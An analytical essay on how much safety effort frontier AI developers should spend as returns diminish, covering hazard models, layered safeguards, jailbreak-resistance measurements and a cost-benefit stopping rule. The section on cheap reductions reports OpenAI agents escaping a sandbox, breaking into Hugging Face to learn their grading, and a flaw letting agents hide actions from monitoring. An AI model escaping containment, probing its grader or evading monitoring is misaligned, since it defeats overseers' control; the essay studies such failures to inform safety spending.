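# How much effort to spend on the last part of the risk from frontier AI

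## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time, spend some of their money and staff time on making those models less dangerous. The early measures usually cost little for the risk they remove. Later ones usually cost more and remove less, so a developer that takes the danger seriously must eventually decide whether to add more.

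Suppose a developer believes its next model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and that another month of work would reduce this to 0.05%. Whether it should do the work depends on what would be lost by spending the month and on the value of a one-in-2,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. But the first question is whether the developer has good grounds for the 0.1% estimate.

Catastrophe here means an outcome that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. The safeguards report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers a broader set of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and many of these would fall short of catastrophe. Residual risk is the probability of catastrophe that remains once a developer's safety measures are in place. More effort could eliminate part of it, called the removable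 risk, but no amount of effort could eliminate the rest, called the floor. According to the Forum, its members test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, apply safeguards if it has, and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable for further training or release. The developer in the example has reached that last step.

Safety effort is anything a developer gives up to lower risk. This includes money, staff, computing power and time, but also usefulness, which people often forget. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats a developer as having a limited willingness to sacrifice the usefulness of an AI system for safety. The sacrifice can be as small as adding a safeguard or as large as declining to train or release a model whose risks the developer cannot control. In this model, one way to measure the sacrifice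 a safeguard requires is by how much it slows the company down.

The marginal return on safety effort is the reduction in risk from one more unit of effort, which in the example is 0.05 percentage points for a month. Returns diminish when each further unit reduces risk by less than the one before. The stopping point is the level of residual risk at which one more unit is no longer worthwhile. Diminishing returns alone are not a reason to stop, since a small reduction in risk can still be worth the effort when the stakes are high enough.

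### Relative and absolute cuts

Cutting a risk from 10% to 5% is the same relative reduction as cutting it from 0.1% to 0.05%, because both halve the risk. The first cut is a hundred times larger in absolute terms, at 5 percentage points rather than 0.05. On average, it prevents one catastrophe in every 20 such decisions, while the second prevents one in every 2,000.

It is easy to slide between the two measures without noticing. Suppose a developer starts at 10% and each month of work halves whatever risk is left. After seven months it is just under 0.08%. Measured in relative terms, the safety team is as productive in the seventh month as it was in the first. Measured in percentage points, the first month removed five, and all the later months together, however many there are, cannot remove more than the other five. One observer could report steady progress and another could report that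 the work had nearly dried up, and both would be describing the same team. (Whether real safety work follows such a curve is a separate matter.)

The absolute cut in risk is the figure to compare with the effort a technique takes, because the expected harm from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its size. The relative cut is a fair measure of how good a technique is, but judging what the technique is worth to a developer also requires knowing the developer's current risk. Halving the risk is worth a hundred times as much at 10% as at 0.1%.

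### Hazard, and how it accumulates

A risk of 0.1% is also incomplete without a period attached. Hazard is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the hazard at time *t* as δ(t) and the probability that civilization survives to that time as

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds).

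The integral is the area under the hazard curve, called cumulative risk. Catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 1% over ten years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Halving the hazard lowers the probability to 4.9% over a century and 39% over a thousand years. But any constant hazard above zero, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the end. Long-run survival has a positive probability only if the total area is finite, so the hazard has to fall toward zero quickly enough to keep it finite. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and halves every decade, the cumulative risk over all future time is only about 1.4%.

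A state risk grows the longer a system is in use or, more generally, the longer the world stays in some condition. A step risk, which some writers call transition risk, comes with each advance to a stronger system. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and uses asteroids as an example of state risk. An impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. Step risk does not generally grow with the length of the transition, and the entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example.

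A frontier model plausibly carries both kinds of risk. Its release may go wrong because it can do something no earlier system could, and each further day in service gives misusers another chance. If the 0.1% in the example is the step risk of a single release, ten such releases carry a combined risk of about 1%, and a hundred, spread over several companies, about 9.5%, assuming the risks are independent. Doing the extra month every time would cut those totals roughly in half, but would take ten months in the first case and a hundred in the second.

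The distinction also affects whether moving faster changes the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the hazard depends only on the state of technology, moving faster along a given path cannot raise cumulative risk, because the world spends less time in each dangerous state. If every new technology is an experiment with its own fixed risk, moving faster makes the experiments happen sooner but the total risk stays the same. Neither result applies to a developer that speeds up by skipping safety work, because that changes the path.

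### Breyer's last 10 percent

The question is older than frontier AI. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who soon joined the US Supreme Court, called it the problem of the last 10 percent. Using an example from his own court, he argued that regulators focus on one risk and try to eliminate the last of it at a price that would buy far more safety elsewhere.

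The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been suing for nearly ten years over a hazardous waste site near Kingston, New Hampshire, and all but one of the defendants had settled. Breyer (1990) recounted in *United States v. Ottati & Goss Inc* that the remaining company had spent about $2.6 million on a cleanup meant to bring PCBs, a group of carcinogenic industrial chemicals, down to 50 parts per million (ppm) in its soil, and volatile compounds such as benzene down to 10 ppm. Lowering the limits to 20 ppm for PCBs and 1 ppm for volatile compounds would cost another $9.3 million. The EPA wanted to incinerate about 5,000 cubic yards of soil and sediment and heat about 14,000 more to drive out the volatile compounds.

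The stricter PCB limit rested almost entirely on a two-page calculation by an agency expert. She assumed that developers would build houses on the site and that small children would eat a little soil there on 245 days a year for three and a half years, about six ounces in all. If the children ate it on only 70 days a year, even 70 ppm might be safe, and the company was aiming for 50 ppm. In the book, Breyer added that the site was a swamp where no children played, and complained of spending $9.3 million on "non-existent dirt-eating children".

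The opinion gives the actual risks for the volatile compounds. The lifetime cancer risk was one in a hundred thousand with soil at 7 ppm and close to one in a million at 1 ppm, a relative cut of 90% and an absolute cut of 0.0009 percentage points.

Victor Flatt, in a review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, found the example less absurd than Breyer did. He pointed out that all children swallow some soil, that swamps attract them, and that the New England weather would let them play outside on much closer to 245 days a year than 70. He objected that Breyer had made no case for stopping at 70 days, though he did not claim that the extra cleanup was worth its price at this site.

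Breyer's own opinion includes evidence against the company's argument that its money had already bought near-absolute safety. After the cleanup, an EPA contractor dug 62 test pits across an area somewhat larger than a football field. The company's contractor, checking the results, found volatile compounds above 10 ppm in 33 of them, in many cases ten times above, and apparently accepted 87 ppm as a reasonable average. Other evidence in the record put the cancer risk from lifetime exposure to 70 ppm at one in ten thousand, ten times the agency's stated goal. The court let the looser PCB limit stand but ordered a further remedy for the volatile compounds. The test pits had shown that, for those compounds at least, the company was nowhere near its last 10 percent.

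AI may differ from a waste site in ways that change the answer. If 50 ppm had proved too much, someone could have returned with an excavator, but nobody could try again after a catastrophe that kills most people or ends human control. The level of risk from AI is also far harder to know. The EPA could measure a concentration and convert it into a cancer risk using contestable assumptions, but a developer has no comparable measurement for an event that has never happened. The hazard from AI also changes quickly. At the waste site, one of the company's experts expected more than half of the volatile compounds to evaporate by 2000 with no further work. No comparable process makes AI safer by default, and the Frontier Model Forum expects some of today's safeguards to become less effective.

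Among these differences, irreversibility favors more effort, but a fast-changing hazard can favor less. A month spent perfecting a model gives only brief protection if its successor will replace it within the year.

### Two disputes

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether the last part of the risk is worth the effort to reduce at all. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may turn up later, but each day of waiting carries a small risk of death, and those risks add up. The background hazard is the danger people face while they wait for a safer AI system. In his models, when the initial risk from AI is low, the best policy is to launch as soon as possible, though exceptionally rapid safety progress may justify a delay of a couple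 of months.

Bostrom's assumptions give a rough answer to the opening example. He puts average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which implies about a 0.2% chance that a given person dies in any one month. The developer's extra month would reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Waiting would therefore expose a person to about four times as much risk as it removes, provided that a successful launch would nearly abolish ordinary mortality. The result depends mostly on that condition, which Bostrom applies to superintelligence. Delaying an ordinary new model by a month would forgo much less.

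He also explicitly counts only the interests of people now alive. He notes from his earlier work that when future generations count too, even very long delays can be worth accepting if they lower the risk. According to the discussion guide *Superintelligence 27*, he judged in the 2014 book that the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the 2026 paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Others take positions in between. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, for example, describes its author's surprise at how easily a risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity. On that view, a developer that has reduced the risk to 0.1% is already well past the point where reducing it further was worthwhile.

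The other dispute is a factual one, over whether developers are anywhere near the last part. In the post from Redwood Research, the author expects AI companies to impose a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. The post gives no derivation for this figure, which is one informed person's expectation. If it is even roughly right, the risk is at least a hundred times that in the opening example, and each halving still removes whole percentage points. The case for leaving a small remainder alone would then have little to do with developers' present choices. Even Bostrom, who argues for speed, starts his tables at 1%.

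The procedure that the Frontier Model Forum describes is weak evidence for the opposite view. A developer that follows it and releases a model with dangerous capabilities has judged the residual risk acceptable, which need not mean that little removable risk is left. The same report acknowledges that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training, and it leaves open whether current methods can reliably give a model the intended goals. One would not expect these weaknesses if the only risk left were the risk that takes the most effort to remove, but they do not establish a probability of catastrophe.

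The Redwood Research author expects to distrust company risk assessments that fall below a regulator's limit, and to doubt the assessment before doubting the limit. Someone with that view would probably question how the developer in the example arrived at 0.1% rather than argue about the month.

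## How much risk each further unit of effort removes

The developer in the opening example expects another month of work to halve its risk. That forecast would be unremarkable in the first month on a problem, but it is optimistic in the tenth, because safety work usually gets harder as it goes on, for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with AI.

One reason returns diminish is that developers tend to make the easier fixes first. A developer that could close an unneeded network connection in an afternoon, or spend three months redesigning how it trains its models, will normally close the connection first. If it always picks the fix that removes the most risk for the effort, each further unit of effort will remove less risk. This assumes that the developer knows which fixes take little effort and makes them, and events at OpenAI in 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption.

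Testing produces the same pattern even when nobody chooses an order. Suppose a system has three flaws, which show up in one test in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, so that it fails about 11% of the time. Finding the most common flaw takes about 10 tests on average, and fixing it removes 10 percentage points of failures. The next takes about 100 tests and removes 1 point, and the rarest takes about 1,000 and removes 0.1. Each flaw takes ten times as long to find as the one before and causes a tenth as many failures, so the reduction in failures per test falls a hundredfold each time. But if only the rarest flaw could lead to catastrophe, fixing the flaws found in the first hundred tests may remove nearly all the failures without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

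Safety measures also overlap. A second filter can only stop what the first let through, so it catches less even if it is just as good. If the two tend to miss the same things, it catches even less.

### Three curves

Write R(x) for the residual risk after x units of effort, and R₀ for the risk at the start. Under exponential decline,

R(x) = R₀ exp(−kx),

every unit removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. The team that halved its risk each month was on this curve, with k at about 0.69. Under power-law decline,

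R(x) = R₀ (1 + x)^(−a),

the fraction shrinks as the work goes on. With a = 1, the first unit halves the risk, halving it again takes two more units, and halving it once more takes another four. A system with a great many flaws, from common to extremely rare, tends to improve like this under testing, because the testers keep finding something but wait longer and longer for it. Under decline to a floor,

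R(x) = F + (R₀ − F) exp(−kx),

where F is the floor, each unit removes a constant fraction of the removable risk, R₀ − F.

Every curve in the table starts at a risk of 10%. On the exponential curve, each unit of effort halves the risk. The power-law curve has a = 1. On the last curve, each unit halves the part of the risk above a floor of 1%.

| Curve | Risk after 1 unit | Risk after 9 units | Risk after 10 units | Removed by the tenth unit | Tenth unit's relative cut |
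|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5% | 0.020% | 0.010% | 0.010 points | 50% |
| Power law | 5% | 1.00% | 0.91% | 0.091 points | 9% |
| Floor at 1% | 5.5% | 1.018% | 1.009% | 0.009 points | 0.9% |

The first unit of effort removes about the same amount of risk on every curve. By the tenth, the gains on the exponential curve and the curve with a floor are again almost equal, at about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the developer with the floor has a hundred times as much risk left. A small marginal return can mean that the work has succeeded or that this kind of work has stopped helping. A developer that decided when to stop by marginal return alone would stop at the same point in both cases. That may be the right point to stop doing more of the same work, but a developer with a 1% floor has much more reason to look for a different kind.

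The power-law curve and the curve with a floor are also easy to confuse because both stand at about 1% after nine units, yet the tenth unit removes ten times as much risk on the power-law curve. The ninth unit removed 0.11 percentage points on the power-law curve and 0.018 on the curve with a floor. To detect that difference, the developer would have to measure its risk to within a few hundredths of a point, which no developer can do for the risk of catastrophe.

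Reducing the risk from 10% to the 0.1% in the opening example takes seven units of effort on the exponential curve and 99 on the power-law curve. If the curve has a floor at 1%, no amount of effort will reduce the risk to 0.1%.

### Layers that fail together

Developers in the Frontier Model Forum typically combine several safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, screening its conversations and restricting who can use it. How much risk another safeguard removes depends both on how good it is and on whether it fails in the same cases as the others.

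If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, together they let through 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third such safeguard, also independent, brings this down to 0.1%. Each layer removes nine-tenths of what was left, so the share of harmful requests that gets through declines exponentially.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share one cause. Perhaps the developer trained all the layers on the same examples, and the examples left out one type of request. The shared cause then lets through 1% of all harmful requests, however many layers there are. Only the other nine points of each layer's misses are independent, so the share that gets past n layers is approximately

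P(n) = βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ,

where m is the miss rate of a single layer (here 10%) and β is the fraction of its misses that come from the shared cause (here a tenth). Two layers let through about 1.8% and three about 1.07%. No number of such layers gets below 1%. Engineers call the shared fault a common-cause failure, and it turns exponential decline into decline to a floor.

A developer that wrongly assumed independence would estimate that three layers let through 0.1% and four let through 0.01%, when the true figures are about ten and a hundred times higher. Adding the fourth layer would remove less than 0.07 percentage points. Halving the shared fraction, from a tenth of each layer's misses to a twentieth, would reduce what three layers let through to 0.59%, an improvement about seven times as large as adding the fourth layer. A layer without the shared weakness could bring the figure below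 the floor.

This is a reason to test safeguards in combination. The Forum's members test them both singly and together, partly because parts that work alone can have new weaknesses when combined. Testing one layer alone gives an estimate of m, but only testing the layers together can give any idea of β.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), comes close to measuring how much risk each further unit of effort removes. It studied classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations and block those that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some were separate AI models that read the conversation, while another, called a probe, used the internal activity of the model it was guarding. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to defeat the safeguards, the scores of two separate-model classifiers were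 more closely correlated than those of one such classifier and the probe. Combining the two classifiers helped a little, but combining one of them with the probe worked much better than either alone, even though the researchers had trained both on the same kind of data.

The comparison probably overstates somewhat how well the combinations perform, because the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to score it. Equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and its partner, though. The correlation across all attempts shows that the probe's errors were more independent, but it is not β and doesn't give the share of attacks that would get past everything.

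### What safeguards against misuse have cost

Anthropic has also published costs and results for successive versions of these classifiers. These figures are about as close as anyone has come to a measured curve of risk against effort, but they measure how well a safeguard prevents misuse, not the probability of catastrophe. A failure in these tests means that someone obtained detailed answers to questions about weapons, and much more would have to happen before that led to a catastrophe.

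The early results show how unequal the layers can be. Sharma and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), took a random sample of prompts from people attacking the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier for incoming messages cut this to 2%, and adding another for the model's answers cut it to 0.5%. Safety training, the most familiar measure, removed only 2 percentage points, while the classifier for incoming messages removed 12. The classifier for answers removed only 1.5 points, though that was three-quarters of what was left. This was a smaller share than the first classifier removed, which may mean that the two overlapped or just that the second was weaker.

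On a different set of attacks, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a success rate of 86% against the unguarded model and 4.4% with the first generation of classifiers. These classifiers increased compute use by 23.7% and the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's original announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the version that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was an earlier prototype, which refused more requests and used more compute. The later version matched it only on synthetic tests.

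Even so, removing more than 80 points for about a quarter more computing power is a large return. The next generation achieved less in absolute terms, because only 4.4 points were left to remove on the same test. It also needed far less extra computing power, though one would expect it to need more.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk breach if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

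| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Attack attempts | High-risk breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

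Using one classifier to check both sides of the conversation cost 50% more than the older system and roughly halved the breach rate. The two-stage design then achieved the same breach rate for less than a fifth of the cost, partly by using a small classifier to check all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to a larger one. Using a probe for the first check cut the cost by another factor of eight.

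Returns diminish when the set of techniques is fixed, but a new technique can make the next reduction in risk take less effort than the last. The table includes only the cost of running the classifiers, not the research that produced them. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design alone. A developer deciding whether to spend another month on safety is mostly deciding whether to fund this kind of research, whose results are hard to predict.

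The breach rates are also less certain than they look. The final design had one breach in 198,000 attempts, but if it were no better than the two-stage design without a probe, it would still have had one or none nearly half the time. Together, the three newer designs had eight breaches in about 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the older system. This is fair evidence that the newer designs are better than the older system, but not that the final design is better than the other two. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and the rewards for attackers changed over time.

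The testing time needed to find a breach did not rise steadily across the designs either. The only attack that got full answers past the whole-conversation classifier took 100 hours to find. The average high-risk breach of the two-stage design took 33 hours, and the one breach of the final design took 30. Experts outside the reward program did get the two-stage design to answer all the questions, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

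Even the size of the drop in the refusal rate depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older system, and the drop from that baseline is about a third.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how much work an expert attacker has to do to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, this effort differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, gives similar figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, with the time needed for some models rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He adds that protection varies by subject, from five hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful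 content. His team has broken every system it has tested. In May 2026, The Star reported in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is less than the earlier seven hours, but the systems and subjects differ, so the comparison doesn't show that progress has stalled.

How much risk the extra hours remove depends on who is attacking. If half of the remaining attackers gave up each hour, about 89% would last ten minutes and fewer than 1% would last seven hours, so a safeguard that took seven hours to break would remove nearly all the risk. But seven hours would hardly deter a small group prepared to spend a week, and a group capable of mass killing is more likely than most to be that patient. Against such attackers, going from ten minutes to seven hours may barely reduce the risk.

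### Cheap reductions left undone

The measurements above each describe one safeguard. Where a developer stands overall is harder to establish, and some of the best evidence comes from a failure. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment, during a test of their hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In practice, OpenAI was relying on the sandbox as its only layer of protection. The models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected the sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

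AI as Normal Technology, a project that opposes treating rogue AI agents as inherently catastrophic, argues that known methods of AI control would have prevented the incident, as would existing norms for running an organization. Control here means restrictions and checks outside the model, as opposed to alignment, which changes the model itself so that it is less likely to act harmfully. If this is right, OpenAI had skipped some of the easiest fixes instead of working through its list from easiest to hardest.

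OpenAI's account lends this some support. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to stop them. The test was easy, though, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it had to catch.

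A known precaution can still take a lot of effort to carry out. In August, OpenAI wrote that raising its security standards had taken substantial engineering and had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes anonymous posts by an OpenAI security engineer, who complained about the many people telling him simply to unplug the models from the internet. He explained that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. In the same article, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that a real separation would in practice mean moving research teams into the data centers. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

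OpenAI ended up with something in between. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced in October that the company now trains its most advanced models offline, with a stored collection of web content instead of the live internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) notes that the system still has some outside connections, which it needs to run and monitor the experiments.

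Those remaining connections are an example of diminishing returns. After July, OpenAI cut many of the links through which a model might reach the internet and kept some that it needed for metrics, logging and authentication. It then spent a lot of computing power on having its own AI agents attack the system. According to Business Standard, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all the services OpenAI had kept. Securing a necessary link takes much more effort than removing an unneeded one, because it requires a long search for vulnerabilities and then a repair.

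The search seems to have had diminishing returns. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reports that the number of new flaws fell considerably as the campaign went on. That could mean that few flaws remained, or only that few remained that these agents could find. OpenAI warned that more capable models might discover others. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that in a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had already found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

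A second escape came on September 20, between the July incident and this testing campaign. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training and put questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring, which OpenAI had expanded since July, caught it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and according to Diario TI the run continued until someone canceled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

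A configuration error is among the easiest faults to fix once someone knows about it. Yet one survived two months of heightened attention, which suggests that the effort lay in finding it, as with the one-in-1,000 flaw. It also suggests that a developer can have many easy fixes still to make without being able to list them. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable systems for eleven days, which seems much longer than it would take to repair one error.

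OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company says it has changed since July. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation that its strongest models continually try to break. It monitors most uses of frontier models inside and outside the company, including all internal uses that involve tools. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training and has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

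Few of these measures are new ideas, which supports the claim that there were known precautions OpenAI had not yet taken. It is less clear how thoroughly it has taken them since. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September the company still called safety cases an aspiration and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

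The July incident is better evidence about containment than about catastrophic risk. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Still, a developer that says only the last part of its catastrophic risk remains would have to explain why it had taken the difficult precautions but not some of the ordinary ones.

### Harder problems with each new model

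All of this treats the curve as fixed, but each new model may start a new one. Many safety researchers regard the July incident mainly as a failure of alignment. AI as Normal Technology says these researchers expect alignment to become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, making incidents more common and more damaging. On that view, better sandboxes have dealt with the easiest part of the problem.

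Paul Christiano, a technology adviser to the US government who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026, is among those who expect reducing the risk to get harder. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj quotes him as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", partly because alignment remains difficult. Christiano thinks the trial-and-error training used for agents could reward them for undermining human control and concealing what they do. He also thinks that if AI systems took over AI research, progress could become very fast, which would make alignment harder and its failure more harmful. He does not think the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

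The total risk can rise even when each unit of safety effort removes a good deal of it. Suppose that each new model doubles the removable risk and that one unit of effort halves it. A developer then needs one unit per model to keep that risk constant. If the problem also becomes harder, so that a unit removes only a quarter of the risk, the same effort per model lets the risk grow by half each time, even if the safety team is as busy and skilled as ever.

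The evidence on whether effort removes less risk as models improve is mixed. Davies found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. He credits the gains to engineering investment, which suggests that safeguards against misuse do not improve or decay on their own as models get smarter. Monitoring looks less robust. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities rise. This is more worrying for a developer than a leaky sandbox, because monitoring was the layer that worked in September.

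*AI as Normal Technology* is cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies invest enough in it, and expects the next unit of effort to achieve more there than in alignment. The incidents at OpenAI make this a reasonable bet for today's models, since some of the missing precautions were familiar ones. The argument is weaker for much more capable models. *AI as Normal Technology* admits to having been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and to having underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. Control may also be more useful in a laboratory than outside it. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, but alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access.

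## What a small reduction is worth and where spending should stop

The developer in the opening example could use another month to halve a 0.1% risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of 330 million, that month would prevent 165,000 deaths on average. Comparing this benefit with the month's cost requires a dollar value for each expected death avoided, and US agencies already use one.

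The value of a statistical life is the sum a society pays per expected death avoided, about $10 million in US policy. It isn't the price of a particular person's life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers estimate these sums by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they spend on bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

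At $10 million per life, the developer's extra month is worth $5,000 to each American, or $1.65 trillion in all. The $10 million figure suits the last part of a risk better than the first, because it comes from choices about risks of around one in 10,000, where people can afford the payment. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income for most people. The figure also covers only deaths, so it can't be used to value a catastrophe that ends human control but leaves people alive.

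### The stopping rule

Let L be the loss from a catastrophe in dollars and R(x) the risk that remains after spending x dollars. Society bears the spending plus the expected loss, x + R(x)L. This total is lowest where one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−R′(x) L = 1.

The left side is the marginal return on safety effort multiplied by the loss. Before this point, another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. After it, another dollar prevents less. (If the first dollar already fails the test and returns only diminish, the best amount is zero.)

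In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari writes the same rule per person as 1/VSL = −δ′(x), where VSL is the value of a statistical life and δ(x) is the risk when x dollars are spent per person. At $10 million per life, spending should stop when another dollar per person lowers each person's risk by less than one in 10 million.

Under this rule, the point where spending should stop depends on how fast risk falls as spending rises, not on a safe level of risk. Two curves of risk against spending can start out identical and still have very different stopping points.

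Valuing the lives of 330 million Americans at $10 million each gives a loss of $3.3 quadrillion. At a starting risk of 1%, the expected loss is $33 trillion. The first $1 billion of spending halves the risk. If every further billion also halves the remaining risk, the fifteenth prevents just over $1 billion of expected loss and the sixteenth only half a billion. Spending should stop near $14.5 billion, when the remaining risk is about 4 in 10 million.

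Suppose instead that risk follows the power-law curve 1/(1 + x), with x in billions of dollars. The first billion again halves the risk, but each later halving costs twice as much as the one before. The rule becomes 33,000/(1 + x)² = 1, and spending stops near $181 billion at a risk of about 5.5 in 100,000. Society spends over twelve times as much as in the previous case and ends with about 126 times the risk. The remaining expected loss is about $182 billion, but spending should still stop there because reducing the loss further would cost more than the reduction is worth.

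The table repeats the calculation for a loss a tenth as large, which corresponds to valuing a life at $1 million, and for a loss a thousand times as large, which it might be if we counted future generations.

| Loss | Spending if each billion halves the risk | Risk left, per million | Spending if risk falls as 1/(1 + x) | Risk left, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 quadrillion | $11.2 billion | 4.4 | $56 billion | 174 |
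| $3.3 quadrillion | $14.5 billion | 0.44 | $181 billion | 55 |
| $3,300 quadrillion | $24.4 billion | 0.00044 | $5.7 trillion | 1.7 |

On the halving curve, the size of the loss hardly affects how much to spend. Making the loss ten thousand times larger only slightly more than doubles the spending. The starting risk doesn't affect the final risk. A society that began at 10% would spend $3.3 billion more and stop at the same final risk. On the slower curve, spending grows with the square root of the loss, so disagreements about the value of a life matter much more.

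Mistaking one curve for the other is expensive. If a society stopped spending at $14.5 billion because it believed it was on the halving curve, but it was actually on the slower one, it would still face a risk of 0.065%. Spending another $1 billion would have prevented about $129 billion of expected loss.

### A ceiling on spending

In 2002 the accounting scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modeled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, they found that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the Gordon-Loeb model to controls on what AI agents may do.

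The bound holds whenever each further dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk as the last dollar did, or a smaller one. Write h(x) = −R′(x)/R(x) for that fraction. At the stopping point x*, the rule gives h(x*) = 1/(R(x*)L). Since h was at least this large for every earlier dollar,

ln(R₀/R(x*)) ≥ x* h(x*) = x*/(R(x*)L).

With u = R(x*)/R₀, this rearranges to x* ≤ R₀L · u ln(1/u), and u ln(1/u) is never larger than 1/e.

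Both curves in the example satisfy the condition. The ceiling is about $12 trillion, far above either stopping point, so 37% is a limit and not a target. The stopping point comes near that limit only when safety is so expensive that it is barely worth buying.

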